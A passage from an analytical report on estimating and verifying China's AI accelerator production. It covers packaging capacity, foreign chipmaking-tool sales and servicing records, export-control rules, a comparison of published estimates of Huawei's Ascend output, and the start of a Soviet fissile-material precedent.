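An analyst can estimate packaging capacity from the number of silicon interposers a line can process. Suppose each interposer measures 1,600 mm², enough for two 400 mm² dies, four HBM stacks and some supporting chips. A 300 mm wafer holds about 27 of them, by the formula used for logic dies. A line that processes 1,000 interposer wafers a month can start about 320,000 packages a year and finish about 260,000 at 80 percent yield. The 910C needs a larger interposer for its bigger dies and eight stacks, so the same line would make fewer of them. The 950PR's memory probably sits outside the interposer, so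 the line could make more 950PRs.

The names of packaging companies are easier to find in public information than their output. Besides JCET and Tongfu, Liao lists Huatian, SJ Semiconductor and Forehope among the firms expanding into advanced packaging. DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor received orders from Huawei for packaging similar to CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining logic and HBM on an interposer. SJ Semiconductor is therefore an obvious site to watch, but the size of the orders is unknown, so they can't be used to bound production.

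Investment figures suggest that capacity is growing quickly. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten major projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion). JCET accounts for 7.8 billion yuan of this. The projects also serve cars and memory, and new plants take time to equip, so the totals can't be converted into accelerators. Bork's *Billions for Advanced Packaging* describes packaging as a strategic bottleneck, whereas Asia Times considers it an area of Chinese strength that US controls have largely spared. Both can be true if demand grows faster than a capable industry can expand. If packaging has ample spare capacity, however, it would not give a verifier a useful upper bound on finished accelerators.

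A state could hide accelerators, as well as DRAM dies, by overstating failures. If 85 percent of packages worked and the state declared 70 percent, it would have 21 percent more accelerators than it admitted, and its records of dies and stacks would still balance. Inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects and prevent anyone from removing their memory, since the Shenzhen workshops show that some stacks survive removal.

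Huawei could also evade the count by sending dies to a foreign packaging contractor under another company's name and bringing back the finished chips. Monitoring only Chinese packaging lines would miss these chips. Some packaging firms on the smuggling route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia have accepted work whose purpose should have looked suspicious.

### When agreement between the estimates is evidence

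Logic, memory and packaging capacity don't have to match. If memory is the constraint, there should be spare logic dies and idle packaging lines. But the dies used, stacks used and packages completed should match once the analyst converts each into finished accelerators. If the analyst counts 400,000 packaged HBM accelerators but known memory could equip only 250,000, the analyst has missed some memory or overcounted the packages.

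Agreement is persuasive only if the estimates could have disagreed. Suppose three estimates of output each have an error of σ on the logarithmic scale, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average is

σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

With σ at 0.4, three independent estimates have a combined error of 0.23. A verifier could then reliably detect a breach of a production cap once output reached about 2.1 times the cap. If the correlation ρ between the estimates is 0.8, the combined error is 0.37 and output would have to reach 3.4 times the cap, little better than the 3.7 times for a single estimate. Closely correlated estimates also tend to agree even when all of them are wrong.

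Packaging yield is a source of shared error because an analyst uses the same yield to convert both die counts and stack counts into finished accelerators. If the analyst assumes 80 percent when the true yield is 60 percent, both estimates are a third too high and still agree.

Published estimates for China share sources as well as assumptions. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its figures on both the 13 million stockpiled stacks and CXMT's wafers. Half of Epoch's total for 2026 comes from the report of 750,000 950PRs, which Tom's Hardware describes as a production target. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But the target and the expectation may come from the same Huawei plan, so the match is weak evidence that Huawei will make the chips.

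Even separate estimates can agree because of an unmeasured assumption. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that its supply-side estimate of China's total compute and a separate demand-side estimate both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The researchers compared results only after finishing, and took the match as a sign that they might be on the right track. But the demand-side article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from a minimum of about 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that China uses 20 percent of its fleet. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 40 percent would give 1.4 million. The 20 percent figure came partly from "the common range proposed by others", so the demand-side estimate may not be fully independent of earlier ones.

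The estimates' independence depends on how the analyst obtained each number. A logic estimate based on a chip designer's yield data and a memory estimate based on deliveries of bonding machines would share little except the packaging yield. A packaging contractor's records could supply that yield and a count of finished packages that relies on neither of the other sources.

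## What foreign tool sales, servicing and spare parts reveal

Chinese fabs make their most advanced chips mostly on foreign machines, so the companies that sell and maintain those machines can learn things that satellites and company filings don't show. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the world's immersion scanners, DUV machines that shine light through a film of water to print finer patterns. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes most of the track machines, which coat wafers with light-sensitive photoresist before printing and develop the pattern afterwards. Among US companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch material, and KLA makes machines that detect flaws. Besi, another Dutch company, makes bonders for packaging.

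| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and export licences | Number, model and first destination of machines | Machines can move or sit in storage |
| Engineers' visits | Which machines are running, and their faults | Engineers see only the machines they service |
| Remote diagnostics | Run rates, errors and condition of parts | The customer can cut the connection |
| Spare parts and consumables | How heavily a fab uses its machines | Fabs keep stocks and can buy elsewhere |

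### Sales and trade data

Public trade figures are in money, and estimating the number of machines from them is error-prone. Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that China has 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023, so its fabs have added at least 170. If the $13 billion paid for 170 machines, they cost about $76 million each. But *China DUV Risks For ASML*, an investor's blog post by helioscapitalpartner, prices the NXT:1950i, an older immersion scanner, at $30 million to $45 million. At those prices, the same money would buy 290 to 430 machines.

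Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue differ. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives 29.1 percent of net sales, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent of €32.7 billion. The 33 percent figure may exclude service income. The difference is about €1.3 billion, enough to buy 18 scanners at €70 million each.

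ASML's records avoid this problem because they show which model each customer bought. The Dutch government has some of the same information. In September 2024 it extended its licence requirement to two older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, according to PhoneArena's *Chinese foundries get bad news from the Netherlands*.

A licence shows where a machine was supposed to go, but the machine may end up elsewhere. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes Chinese firms taking delivery of tools at a warehouse and later moving them into any fab they like. Sometimes the wafers can move instead of the tool. Two SMIC fabs share an overhead track that carries wafers between buildings, although US rules restrict only one of them. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable. A verifier calculating a production ceiling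 should do the same, at least for plants that are close together.

Tool sales can also overstate current production because some of the machines are stockpiled. IO+ reports that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. An analyst who ignores these machines, however, will underestimate how quickly production can grow.

### From a scanner count to a capacity ceiling

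The limit that scanners set on wafer starts, illustrated earlier with round numbers, can be written as a formula:

wafer starts per month ≤ scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ passes per wafer

The NXT:1950i can process 175 wafers an hour, according to helioscapitalpartner. The number of immersion passes each wafer needs is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7nm process needs about 19 multipatterning masks without EUV and about 10 with it. That count stops at the second layer of metal wiring, so 19 is a minimum. SMIC's process has more than 60 lithography layers, but simpler scanners can print the coarser ones, so the true number of immersion passes is probably between 19 and 60.

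Uptime is an assumption here. If a scanner runs 80 percent of the time, it completes about 102,000 passes in a 730-hour month.

| | 19 passes per wafer | 60 passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly wafer starts per scanner | 5,400 | 1,700 |
| Scanners needed for 20,000 starts a month | 4 | 12 |
| Scanners needed for 45,000 starts a month | 9 | 27 |
| Ceiling for 340 scanners | 1.8 million | 580,000 |

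Counting every scanner in the country gives a ceiling on advanced chip production that is far too high to be useful. Even if each wafer needs 60 passes, 340 scanners could process about 13 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Most of these scanners are used for other products, including DRAM and 28nm chips, and some may be too old for 7nm-class work, so an analyst has to know which ones serve the advanced lines.

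A small error in that list could hide enough scanners to print the logic for 1.07 million Ascend 950s, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At the middle defect density used earlier, that logic takes about 3,500 wafers a month. Three scanners could expose that many even if each wafer needed 60 passes, and three is less than 1 percent of ASML's scanners in China. An undeclared line would need many other machines too.

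A verifier who wants a safe upper limit should assume the fewest plausible passes, the fastest scanner and high uptime. Raising the assumed throughput to 250 wafers an hour, for example, would raise every ceiling in the table by 43 percent. The result would still not estimate accelerator output, since Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's production more than logic does.

Tokyo Electron's records could be used to check ASML's. A fab has to pair each scanner with a track machine, and Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. If a plant had bought 25 tracks for immersion work but only 20 immersion scanners from ASML, the other five scanners might be second-hand, Chinese or from Nikon, the only other established maker. Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

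### What service engineers and remote connections show

Sales records end at delivery, but servicing continues as long as the fab uses the machine. ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees and plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules. An engineer who visits a fab can confirm that a scanner is there and working, and may be able to read from its logs how many wafers it has exposed since the last visit.

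ASML can also diagnose faults remotely. Gerhardt (2025), an ASML employee, says in the presentation *A World Wide Secure Web* that the company has used the secureWISE system since 2005 and that it supports all of ASML's machines. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a summary by the system's vendor, PDF Solutions, lists round-the-clock performance monitoring, predictive maintenance and yield optimization among the uses of remote connections. It is unclear whether SMIC's advanced lines are connected and, if so, what data they send.

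Chipmakers have long worried about what such connections reveal. Castain and Shade (2002) asked how a chipmaker could allow remote diagnosis without letting proprietary information out of the fab. At about that time, the American chipmaker LSI Logic made suppliers justify requests for remote access before letting them into its network, according to Semiconductor Digest. Industry guidelines reported by CIOL list processing recipes, run rates and diagnostic data among the machine information that needs protection. Run rates would be most useful to a verifier, because they would replace the formula's assumed throughput and uptime with measured values.

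Toolmakers can also withhold data from fabs. SEMI, the industry's standards body, uses the term "nonshareable" for data that the toolmaker does not make available to the fab. A toolmaker may therefore be able to read things about a machine that its owner can't. But the data can leave only through the fab's network or with a visiting engineer, and the fab can stop both.

Data on flaws would be especially valuable, because outsiders can't measure yield. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography machines at about 40 percent. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 flaws per square centimetre for SMIC's 7nm process, which would give a yield of 57 percent on the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die. If the 40 percent figure applies to a die of that size, a wafer would produce 57 good dies at the lower yield and 82 at the higher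 one. KLA's machines map the flaws on a wafer, so an engineer who maintained them on an advanced line might learn which estimate is closer. Since 2022, US rules have barred KLA's American engineers from working on those lines without a licence.

### Spare parts and photoresist

How often a fab replaces parts that wear out with use gives a rough measure of how many wafers it processes. The laser in a scanner, for example, ages with the number of pulses it fires, so a fab that exposes twice as many wafers needs replacement modules about twice as often. ASML owns Cymer, one of the main makers of these lasers, and also controls some of the information needed for repairs. According to ASML's *Registering for CustomerNet*, only verified owners of its machines and their employees can access its spare parts lists and service documents.

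Orders for spare parts are a poor guide to a fab's activity in any single month, because fabs keep stocks. Fabs can also get parts without ordering them from the toolmaker. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes Chinese engineers building an EUV prototype with components from old ASML machines and from second-hand markets, where intermediary companies hid the buyer. Fabs could use the same sources to keep their scanners running.

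Photoresist follows production more closely, since the track applies a fresh coat before each exposure. If each coat takes two millilitres, a round number for illustration, a line that starts 45,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 19 to 60 times would use 1,700 to 5,400 litres a month. At half capacity, the line would use half as much with the same number of scanners. Photoresist also deteriorates in storage, so it is harder to stockpile than metal parts.

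Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, hold 72.5 percent of the market for the family of photoresists that immersion scanners use, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for the immersion grades. The four companies' combined delivery records could show which Chinese sites are running immersion lithography and how much. They would show whether a site was making accelerators, phone chips or DRAM only if each product used a recognisable type of resist.

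### The rules on servicing

US rules began to limit servicing in October 2022. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* summarises them. American companies and individuals need a licence to supply equipment, technology or services for making advanced logic (14nm or 16nm and below, with non-planar transistors), DRAM with a half-pitch of 18nm or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. US citizens and green card holders also need one to help develop or produce chips at certain Chinese fabs.

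Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, but they did not copy the US restrictions on particular fabs. In April 2024 Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said the company could still service its machines in China, though in a limited number of cases "not with U.S. content".

US companies also found a way around the rules. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that Lam could legally sell an advanced etching chamber made in Malaysia to a restricted Chinese fab if no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The fab still had a foreign supplier, but the people with access to its production lines were no longer American.

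The Netherlands began requiring licences for older scanners in September 2024. ASML may now carry out basic maintenance in China, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company may not make upgrades that improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits.

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a much stricter bill, the MATCH Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines servicing as in-person or remote work that includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. That covers almost all the after-sale work through which a toolmaker could learn about a fab. Allied governments would have 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to match US restrictions. If they did not, the United States would require licences for servicing at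 covered Chinese plants and would have a policy of refusing them. The covered plants include all those run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

The bill would also ban some kinds of machine throughout China. As introduced, it listed immersion scanners, cryogenic etching machines and the tools that make through-silicon vias for HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment has limited the countrywide ban to lithography. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce. In early December 2026 Congress had not yet decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop it, Zhang reports. China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties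 for foreign companies that break contracts in order to comply with another country's sanctions, according to IO+.

### Slowing the fab or watching it

Withdrawing service would slow Chinese fabs, but it would also remove the foreign engineers who can see what the machines are doing. Predictions differ on how quickly the fabs would suffer. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, thinks the Act could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the strictest form of US control to leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months".

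Production of advanced logic might fall less than they imply, because it needs so few scanners. If Chinese engineers had to strip ten machines for parts to keep one running, a fleet of 340 would still leave 30 working scanners, enough for 45,000 wafer starts a month even at 60 passes per wafer. This is an extreme case. The machines belong to competing companies, their parts are not all interchangeable, and a scanner can need adjustment even when no part is broken. But a government that put AI chips first could let most of the lost production be ordinary chips.

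As soon as ASML's engineers left, an outside analyst would no longer know how many scanners were working. If uptime could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, that alone would make the capacity ceiling uncertain by a factor of two. Chinese toolmakers might also gain. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned scanner maker, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

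By providing basic maintenance without upgrades, roughly as ASML does now, toolmakers can keep observing a fab while limiting how much it improves. The Dutch government could go further and make licences conditional on reports of each scanner's location and wafer count. But toolmakers promise their customers confidentiality, and a law overriding that promise would show every Chinese fab that its suppliers were reporting on it. Using the same data covertly would work only until someone exposed it. Either way, Chinese fabs would have a new reason to disconnect their machines and buy domestic ones. Using the records would be safer if China consented to their release as part of an agreement.

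### How fast Chinese tools are replacing foreign ones

Foreign suppliers already account for a shrinking share of chipmaking-tool sales in China, so their sales records reveal less. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times. The mix of tools installed in fabs changes more slowly than annual sales because fabs keep machines for many years. Local suppliers' progress also differs widely between types of tool, as shown in the table, which draws mainly on Tom's Hardware and AI Futures Project.

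| Equipment or material | Foreign suppliers | Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition and cleaning | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Fabs are buying domestic tools in growing numbers |
| Track machines | Tokyo Electron, 89% of the world market in 2022 | Kingsemi has reached 28nm and is aiming for 14nm |
| Immersion scanners | ASML, 98.7% of the world market | Five planned for 2026 |
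| Lasers for scanners | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, over 80% | Prototype for 65nm to 90nm-class scanners |
| Immersion photoresist | Mainly Japanese companies | Under 1% of the market |

Records on foreign etching and deposition tools will probably lose their value first, because Chinese companies make competing machines. AMEC sells etching tools, Naura sells both kinds, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, showed its own at a trade fair in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected AMEC to take over much of the market for established kinds of etching whatever Western governments did. They also reported that Chinese fabs install domestic tools beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, so the foreign tools help to calibrate their replacements.

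Lithography is much further behind. SMEE, for years the leading Chinese scanner maker, has sold hardly any of its 90nm machines. Aishengna is thought to have absorbed engineers from SMEE and another developer, Yuliangsheng. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) cites a plan to build five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. The five planned for 2026 are under 4 percent of the roughly 130 ASML expects to ship this year.

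These machines are unlikely to print 7nm-class chips in volume soon. AI Futures Project expects them to do so around 2035 (range 2032 to 2038), because ASML took about a decade to go from a machine like Yuliangsheng's 28nm prototype to commercial 7nm production. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has predicted fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. The 2035 forecast relies on the history of one company, and China could move faster because it can study ASML's machines, hire its former staff and spend state money without expecting a profit. But Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic scanners while they can still run ASML's.

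Domestic scanners could make the count less reliable well before they can make accelerators. A fab could use them for 28nm chips and move its ASML scanners to 7nm-class work. If two Chinese scanners did the work of one from ASML, the 20 planned for 2027 would free ten ASML scanners, enough for an additional 17,000 to 54,000 advanced wafers a month by the figures above. This shift would not appear in ASML's sales records, although its engineers might notice that the machines had moved or were running different jobs.

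Photoresist sales may stay visible longest, because even a Chinese-made scanner needs photoresist. Quality holds Chinese suppliers back more than factory size does. Nata Opto-electronic can make 50 tons a year of the relevant family of resists, or about 4,200 litres a month. By the earlier calculation, a 45,000-wafer advanced line would need 1,700 to 5,400 litres. Nata passed a customer's tests in 2020 but has sold little since, and the chairman of another supplier, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away.

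## How far published estimates of Huawei's output have agreed

Published estimates of how many accelerators Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Because the year is over, it can be used to test how well outsiders estimate production. Most of the estimates are close to each other once they count the same thing, but several rely on the same source, and the US government's estimate is a quarter of the most common one.

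### The figures for 2025

The government's figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who spoke to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". This was a ceiling on one company's capacity, but some reports dropped the ceiling or applied the figure to all of China. Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) kept the ceiling, while Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000". Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, said Kessler expected China's production to reach that number. In 2026 The Wire China described the figure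 as an estimate for the whole country and attributed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Most of the other figures also reached the public second-hand. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes the bank Mizuho as putting Ascend sales "potentially at 700k+ units". TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), which repeats Wccftech's report, omits "potentially" from its headline. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries a Bloomberg story based on accounts from unnamed people who knew Huawei's plans. The Wire China reviewed a report to the US government in which Nvidia gave its estimate. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* relays data from the market research firm IDC. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes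 two assumptions about Huawei's output instead of estimating it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch chose its figure and lists one from the broker Bernstein.

| Estimator | Date | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 or more | 910A, 910B and 910C units |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
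| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends shipped, with TSMC and SMIC dies |
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only, including dies from inventory |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs only, as assumptions |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Huawei's AI chip sales |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | All Ascends, with foreign parts |
| IDC | 2026 | About 812,000 | Cards shipped in China |

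### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 covers only the 910C, so it can't be compared directly with the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues. Gulf News also gives a figure of up to 1 million dies for all Ascend chips in 2025. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000, leaving enough for up to 400,000 single-die 910Bs. The total would then be up to 700,000 accelerators, which is 13 percent below 805,000 and matches Bernstein's total.

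The sources still disagree about the mix of chips. Bloomberg's sources and Bernstein estimate 300,000 to 350,000 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues estimate 653,000. By Epoch's figures, a 910C does about 0.79 times as much arithmetic as an H100, and a 910B about 0.34 times as much. Bernstein's estimate therefore comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and Patel and colleagues' to about 570,000. Patel and colleagues' total is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's in units but 43 percent higher in compute.

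If every estimator had counted all finished Ascends, wherever their parts came from, all the figures except the Commerce Department's and McGuire's would range from 700,000 to 1 million. IDC's count leaves out exports, but these are probably small. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

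Differing definitions may also explain the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips. Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The figure would then not contradict the other estimates, because Huawei relied on foreign memory. But by the earlier calculation, Chinese-made memory was enough for only about 20,000 910Cs in 2025, so 200,000 would be correct as a ceiling but about ten times too high as an estimate.

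Kessler's quoted words don't limit his figure to all-Chinese chips. He may instead have meant chips with logic from SMIC and memory from anywhere, which would make the gap wider. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascends, more than seven times Kessler's ceiling. McGuire reads their forecast as 1.5 million dies, still enough for about 1 million Ascends, or five times the ceiling. If Kessler meant every Ascend that Huawei could finish, the gap is the original factor of four.

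McGuire suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the 910Bs and 910Cs. His evidence is that Huawei's chips for 2026 are less powerful than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC was struggling to make the older design. TSMC made enough dies to supply all of Huawei's shipments, so a total of 805,000 is compatible with very low output at SMIC. Estimates of finished accelerators can therefore agree even when SMIC's own output, which matters most for monitoring Chinese fabs, is uncertain by a factor of five or more.

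### Who relies on whom

Three of the figures other than IDC's are close to 800,000, but they amount to only one estimate, made by Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI combined outside analysts' figures and gave the most weight to those from Patel's team because they were the most detailed. McGuire reached 800,000 by doubling his own assumption of 400,000.

McGuire called the doubled figure "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He cites their firm, SemiAnalysis, as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. The closest figure in their article, 250,000 to 300,000, is a forecast for 2026 that assumes Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, so he probably confused the two years.

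Nvidia's estimate of 1 million adds little independent evidence, because its report contained no new modelling. According to The Wire China, Nvidia cited SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

IDC's figure is the best candidate for independent support. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* describes it as a count of shipped accelerator cards. IDC also put Cambricon's shipments at 116,000, while the Shanghai-listed company reported selling 117,436 units. Epoch thinks about 7,000 of those were small chips for other uses, so IDC was probably within about 5 percent. But if IDC took its Cambricon figure from the company's accounts, the match is little evidence that its Huawei figure is accurate.

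Patel and colleagues, Epoch and IDC agree on Huawei's output to within 2 percent, but this more likely reflects shared information or luck than precision. Epoch's estimates of Nvidia's sales, which are based on detailed quarterly revenue, were about 8 percent above Nvidia's own count for one generation of chips and 15 percent below it for the next. Huawei discloses far less than Nvidia, so its output is harder to estimate.

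The estimates share too many inputs to justify 90 percent confidence even in the wider range of 700,000 to 1 million. If that confidence were justified, a verifier could reliably detect a breach of a production cap once output was 1.4 times the limit.

### What each source stood to gain

Kessler had reasons to make China's output sound both low and threatening. A low figure made his department's export controls look effective. But he was also asking Congress for a $303 million budget, including a 133 percent increase for enforcement, according to Nimitz Tech. He warned the subcommittee against "a false sense of security".

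Nvidia wanted permission to sell its H200 chip in China and argued that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia were kept out. A high estimate of Huawei's output supported that argument. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself.

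Patel and colleagues want tighter controls, especially on memory. Their high figure for 2025 shows how much Huawei could produce with foreign parts, and their low forecast for 2026 shows how much cutting off those parts might limit production.

McGuire, who helped design the US controls and wants to keep them, chose a high estimate of Huawei's output to show that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. His argument is stronger because a lower estimate would have favored his position, but the choice also means that the 800,000 figure is not evidence of what Huawei produced.

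### What later evidence shows

Teardowns confirmed that the 910C had foreign parts but did not show how many 910Cs Huawei made. Revenue is a better check on the total. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. That is about $9,400 per chip if Huawei sold 800,000 chips, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The higher figure is about what Nvidia charges for chips several times as powerful, so Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 is very unlikely to cover all the Ascends Huawei sold.

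Without a reliable price per chip, Huawei's revenue can't be used to choose between the higher figures. Epoch calculates that Cambricon's main accelerator sold for about $8,500 in 2025. At that price, Huawei's revenue would correspond to about 880,000 chips. But the Cambricon chip does only a third as much arithmetic as a 910C. If Huawei charged the same price per unit of compute and sold the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues estimate, its revenue would correspond to only about 325,000 chips.

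The revenue may also cover different products from the chip counts. If it includes server sales, the number of chips would look too high. Gulf News reported that Huawei reserved about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Some of these may have brought in no revenue.

Huawei has released one deployment figure. In September 2026 it said that more than 1,000 super-nodes built from 910Cs were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node links many accelerators to work as one system. If each holds 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs. But these could include chips from 2024 and 2026, so the figure does not rule out any of the estimates for 2025.

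Buyers' records could help more. Cambricon disclosed that its largest customer provided 79 percent of its revenue in 2024. That is close to ByteDance's share of Cambricon's output in press reports, which said it bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 accelerators made that year, or 80 percent. A similar check on Huawei would need purchase figures from customers such as Alibaba and Tencent. Nothing published so far confirms any of the totals for 2025.

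### The forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ more than the figures for 2025. Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. These would account for all 1.6 million dies in the sources' total, so the plan was for 700,000 accelerators. McGuire assumed 1 million in one scenario and 2 million in the other. Patel and colleagues expected fewer than 1 million without more foreign memory, and Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million.

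The latest reports are compatible with Epoch's figure but don't confirm it. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, 60 percent more than in 2025. If Huawei sold 800,000 chips in 2025 and its average price stayed the same, it would sell 1.28 million in 2026. Selling 1.5 million for the same revenue would require the average price to fall to $8,000. This is plausible if half of the chips are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory. However, full-scale shipments of the 950PR were due only in the second half of the year, and strong demand has reportedly raised its price by about 20 percent.

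*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Sales should therefore be close to production, but the shortage does not show how large either is. Huawei's Xu claims, based on the company's own data, that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive has said that his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, so Huawei could outsell it with very few chips.

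### How to read an estimate

Anyone using a figure for Huawei's output should ask five questions:

1. What is one unit? The same 1.6 million dies could make 1.6 million 910Bs, 800,000 910Cs or 400,000 four-die chips, before packaging losses.
2. What period does it cover? Nvidia's report predicted that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, which is a running total. It also predicted a rate of 50,000 a month, which would equal 600,000 a year only if SMIC kept it up for 12 months.
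3. Does it include stocks? Bloomberg's figures included dies that Huawei already had, so they describe what it could ship and not what SMIC could make that year.
4. What does the range cover? Epoch gives a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Bernstein's mix comes to about 400,000, which is outside it, so the range doesn't cover the full disagreement among analysts.
5. Where did the number come from? Two figures that trace back to the same analyst count as one.

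## How accurate Western estimates of Soviet fissile material were

For four decades the United States and its allies tried to estimate, mostly from a distance, how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union made. This is the closest precedent for estimating a country's chip production without its consent. Western analysts found all the main Soviet plants and could put a reasonable upper limit on plutonium production. Their estimates of enriched uranium were much worse, although they knew fairly accurately how much electricity the most important early plant used.

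Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share to about 90 percent for weapons. The early Soviet enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and uses a lot of electricity.

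### Plutonium and krypton-85

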